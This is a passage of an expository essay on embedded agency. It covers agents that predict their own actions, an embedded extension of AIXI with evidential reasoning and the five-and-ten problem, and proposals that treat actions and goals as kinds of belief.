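A reviewer sketched how an agent could learn part of the answer. The agent watches two switches. One tends to follow its predictions and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it keeps predicting "up" for both, and only the left switch goes up much more than half the time, it gains evidence that it controls the left one. This works if the agent's beliefs move toward its predictions. The designer must still specify which of the agent's probabilities the switch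 can respond to.

Someone might also respond to b itself, like the researcher in retro blackmail who studies an agent's source code. The agent would then need another function to describe how the world responds to b, and perhaps another after that. Demski leaves this regress for future work.

### Predicting oneself along with the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that predict their own actions, but these agents don't act by carrying out their predictions. The paper extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theory of an ideal agent that predicts its observations but treats its own decisions as separate from the world. Meulemans and colleagues include the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis, which they call a universe, gives probabilities for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

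At each step the agent does the following:

1. It averages its universes by their current weights. This gives a probability for its own next action, and a probability for each observation that might follow a given action.
2. It uses the probabilities of the observations to calculate the value of each plan, and takes the first action of the best one. It ignores the prediction of its own action.
3. It updates the weights on both the action it took and what it observed.

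Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that plan only a few steps ahead and assume that, after those steps, they will act as they predict. Self-prediction does affect what these agents choose.

An action is evidence about which universe the agent is in, so the rule is a form of evidential decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, suppose Emmy gives a weight of 0.4 to universes in which both players cooperate, 0.4 to those in which both defect, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed cases. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.8, so she expects $1.60, compared with $1.40 if she defects. A causal decision theorist wouldn't update on the action and so would defect.

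Meulemans and colleagues measure this kind of connection by comparing a universe's weight with the product of the weights of its two parts, the agent's policy and the environment. Emmy's policy of cooperating has a weight of 0.5, and so does an environment in which the other player cooperates. If the two were independent, the universe that combines them would have a weight of 0.25, but its weight is 0.4. An agent whose prior contains no such connections behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that leaves itself out of its hypotheses. They prove that a prior that gives more weight to universes with short descriptions always contains some connections, because two similar agents take less text to describe than two unrelated ones.

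### When the truth is among the hypotheses

The main results assume that the agent gives some weight to the true universe, a condition called a grain of truth. The true universe contains the agent, including its hypotheses and weights. If a designer adds the agent's policy to its opponent's hypotheses, the opponent's best policy may change. Adding the opponent's new policy to the agent's hypotheses may then change the agent's policy again. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this loop by using a predictor that can be part of the programs it predicts, and they prove that such a predictor exists, though it is an ideal, like AIXI.

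Given a grain of truth, the agent's predictions of its own actions and its observations almost surely converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games, the agents approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs can include connections between similar agents, so mutual cooperation is possible where standard game theory rules it out. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, which depends on the agents' priors.

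Convergence concerns the histories that occur, so it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose Emmy cares only about today's reward, the possible rewards are $0, $1, $5 and $10, and she starts with these universes:

| Universe | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| She takes the $5 every day and gets $5 | 0.93 |
| She takes the $10 every day and gets $10 | 0.01 |
| She takes the $10 every day and gets nothing | 0.05 |
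| Her actions and rewards are random | 0.01 |

The paper also requires every history to have a nonzero probability, which the random universe ensures. If Emmy were certain not to take an action, her expectations after that action would be undefined.

On the first day, taking the $5 has an expected value of just under $5. If she takes the $10, the first universe is excluded and the other three give an average of about $1.85, so she takes the $5. This refutes both universes in which she takes the $10, including the one with the right payoff. From then on, her estimate for the $10 comes only from the random universe, where the average reward is $4. She takes the $5 forever, although she meets both conditions and her predictions become perfect.

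If Emmy's prior left out the universe in which the $10 brings nothing, taking the $10 would have an expected value of $8 on the first day, and she would take it. Meulemans and colleagues describe their agents as acting as if their actions decided which universe they live in. Here the prior determines which of two consistent universes Emmy ends up in. A prior over all computable universes would include many in which she switches to the $10 later, with good results in some and bad results in others. Her choice would depend on how much weight the prior gave to each kind.

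The framework largely assumes an answer to the indexing problem. Each history belongs to one agent, and the agent's present decision is the next action in that history. The agent also calculates its probabilities exactly, so it never has to choose between an earlier day's beliefs and a later day's. The prior determines which other programs and earlier cases count as similar.

### Actions and goals as kinds of belief

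*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, which built on logical induction in 2026, tries to define actions without singling them out in advance. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the agent holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because a person who expects to grab the glass then does so. A goal is a belief that the agent thinks probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the agent, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the agent thinks it unlikely. Richard Ngo's *agents as webs of beliefs* also tries to unify beliefs, goals and actions.

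Defining an action as a self-fulfilling belief is too broad, since "I will be hydrated" also comes true when the agent believes it. To exclude such consequences, the essay uses the causal chain from the agent's beliefs through an actuator, such as an arm, to the rest of the world. It defines the actions as the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that contains all the information the agent's other beliefs give about the actuator. This set includes "I grab that glass" but not "I will be hydrated", which describes a result later in the chain.

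This correction requires the agent to know what its actuator is. This matters because the news network's forecasts of bank runs are also self-fulfilling, even though the network doesn't run the banks. The definition also doesn't identify which decision the agent is making now. "I take the $10 today" and "I take the $10 next Friday" may both come true because Emmy believes them, and she needs to know which one her arm is about to carry out.

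The writer also acknowledges that the theory has no full mathematical model and that its definition of a goal excludes ambitions that seem unlikely at first. A child who will one day win an Olympic medal, for example, probably doesn't expect to. The writer suggests that such an ambition is a bias strong enough to make other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, adjust to it.

### A preference for the $5 note

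The writer later applied this idea to Garrabrant's five-and-ten example. The order of TradingFirm's list amounts to a bias towards the beliefs of the traders at the top. On this reading, if Emmy has a rich trader that bets against the $10, she strongly prefers the $5 and hasn't failed at anything. A utility function that ranks the $10 higher doesn't describe her. A designer who wants her to take the $10 can reorder the traders.

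This reading predicts her behaviour, which is what the writer wants from a theory of preferences. But the preference can disappear when Emmy learns a fact. In the simple version of the problem, a short proof of what the $10 is worth makes her switch notes. A person who switched for that reason would usually be correcting a mistake. The reading is also little help to a designer who specified U_n and wants Emmy to maximize it. The designer is told to reorder the traders, but not how to find a good order without knowing which note is better.

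The writer also suggests that people feel they have a choice because they are uncertain where their own reasoning will lead. A logical inductor's price for each sentence eventually settles, so an agent built this way would lose its sense of choosing as it approached the ideal. The writer calls this consequence unpleasant.

The consequence doesn't always follow for an agent that makes a new decision every day. The price of "A_1000 = 10" settles, but a different sentence describes Emmy's choice on day 1,001. If she always takes the same note, the market's prices come to reflect the pattern and she becomes nearly certain of each new choice in advance, but she never becomes certain if she keeps exploring at a constant rate.

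The writer follows a suggestion of Ngo's and considers looking for choice in an earlier theory of self-referring probabilities instead. In that theory, a reasoner always keeps an infinitely small doubt about its own beliefs, and more than one set of beliefs can be consistent. Emmy would then still have a choice when she was almost certain of her action, but she would need a rule such as Demski's to choose among the consistent sets.
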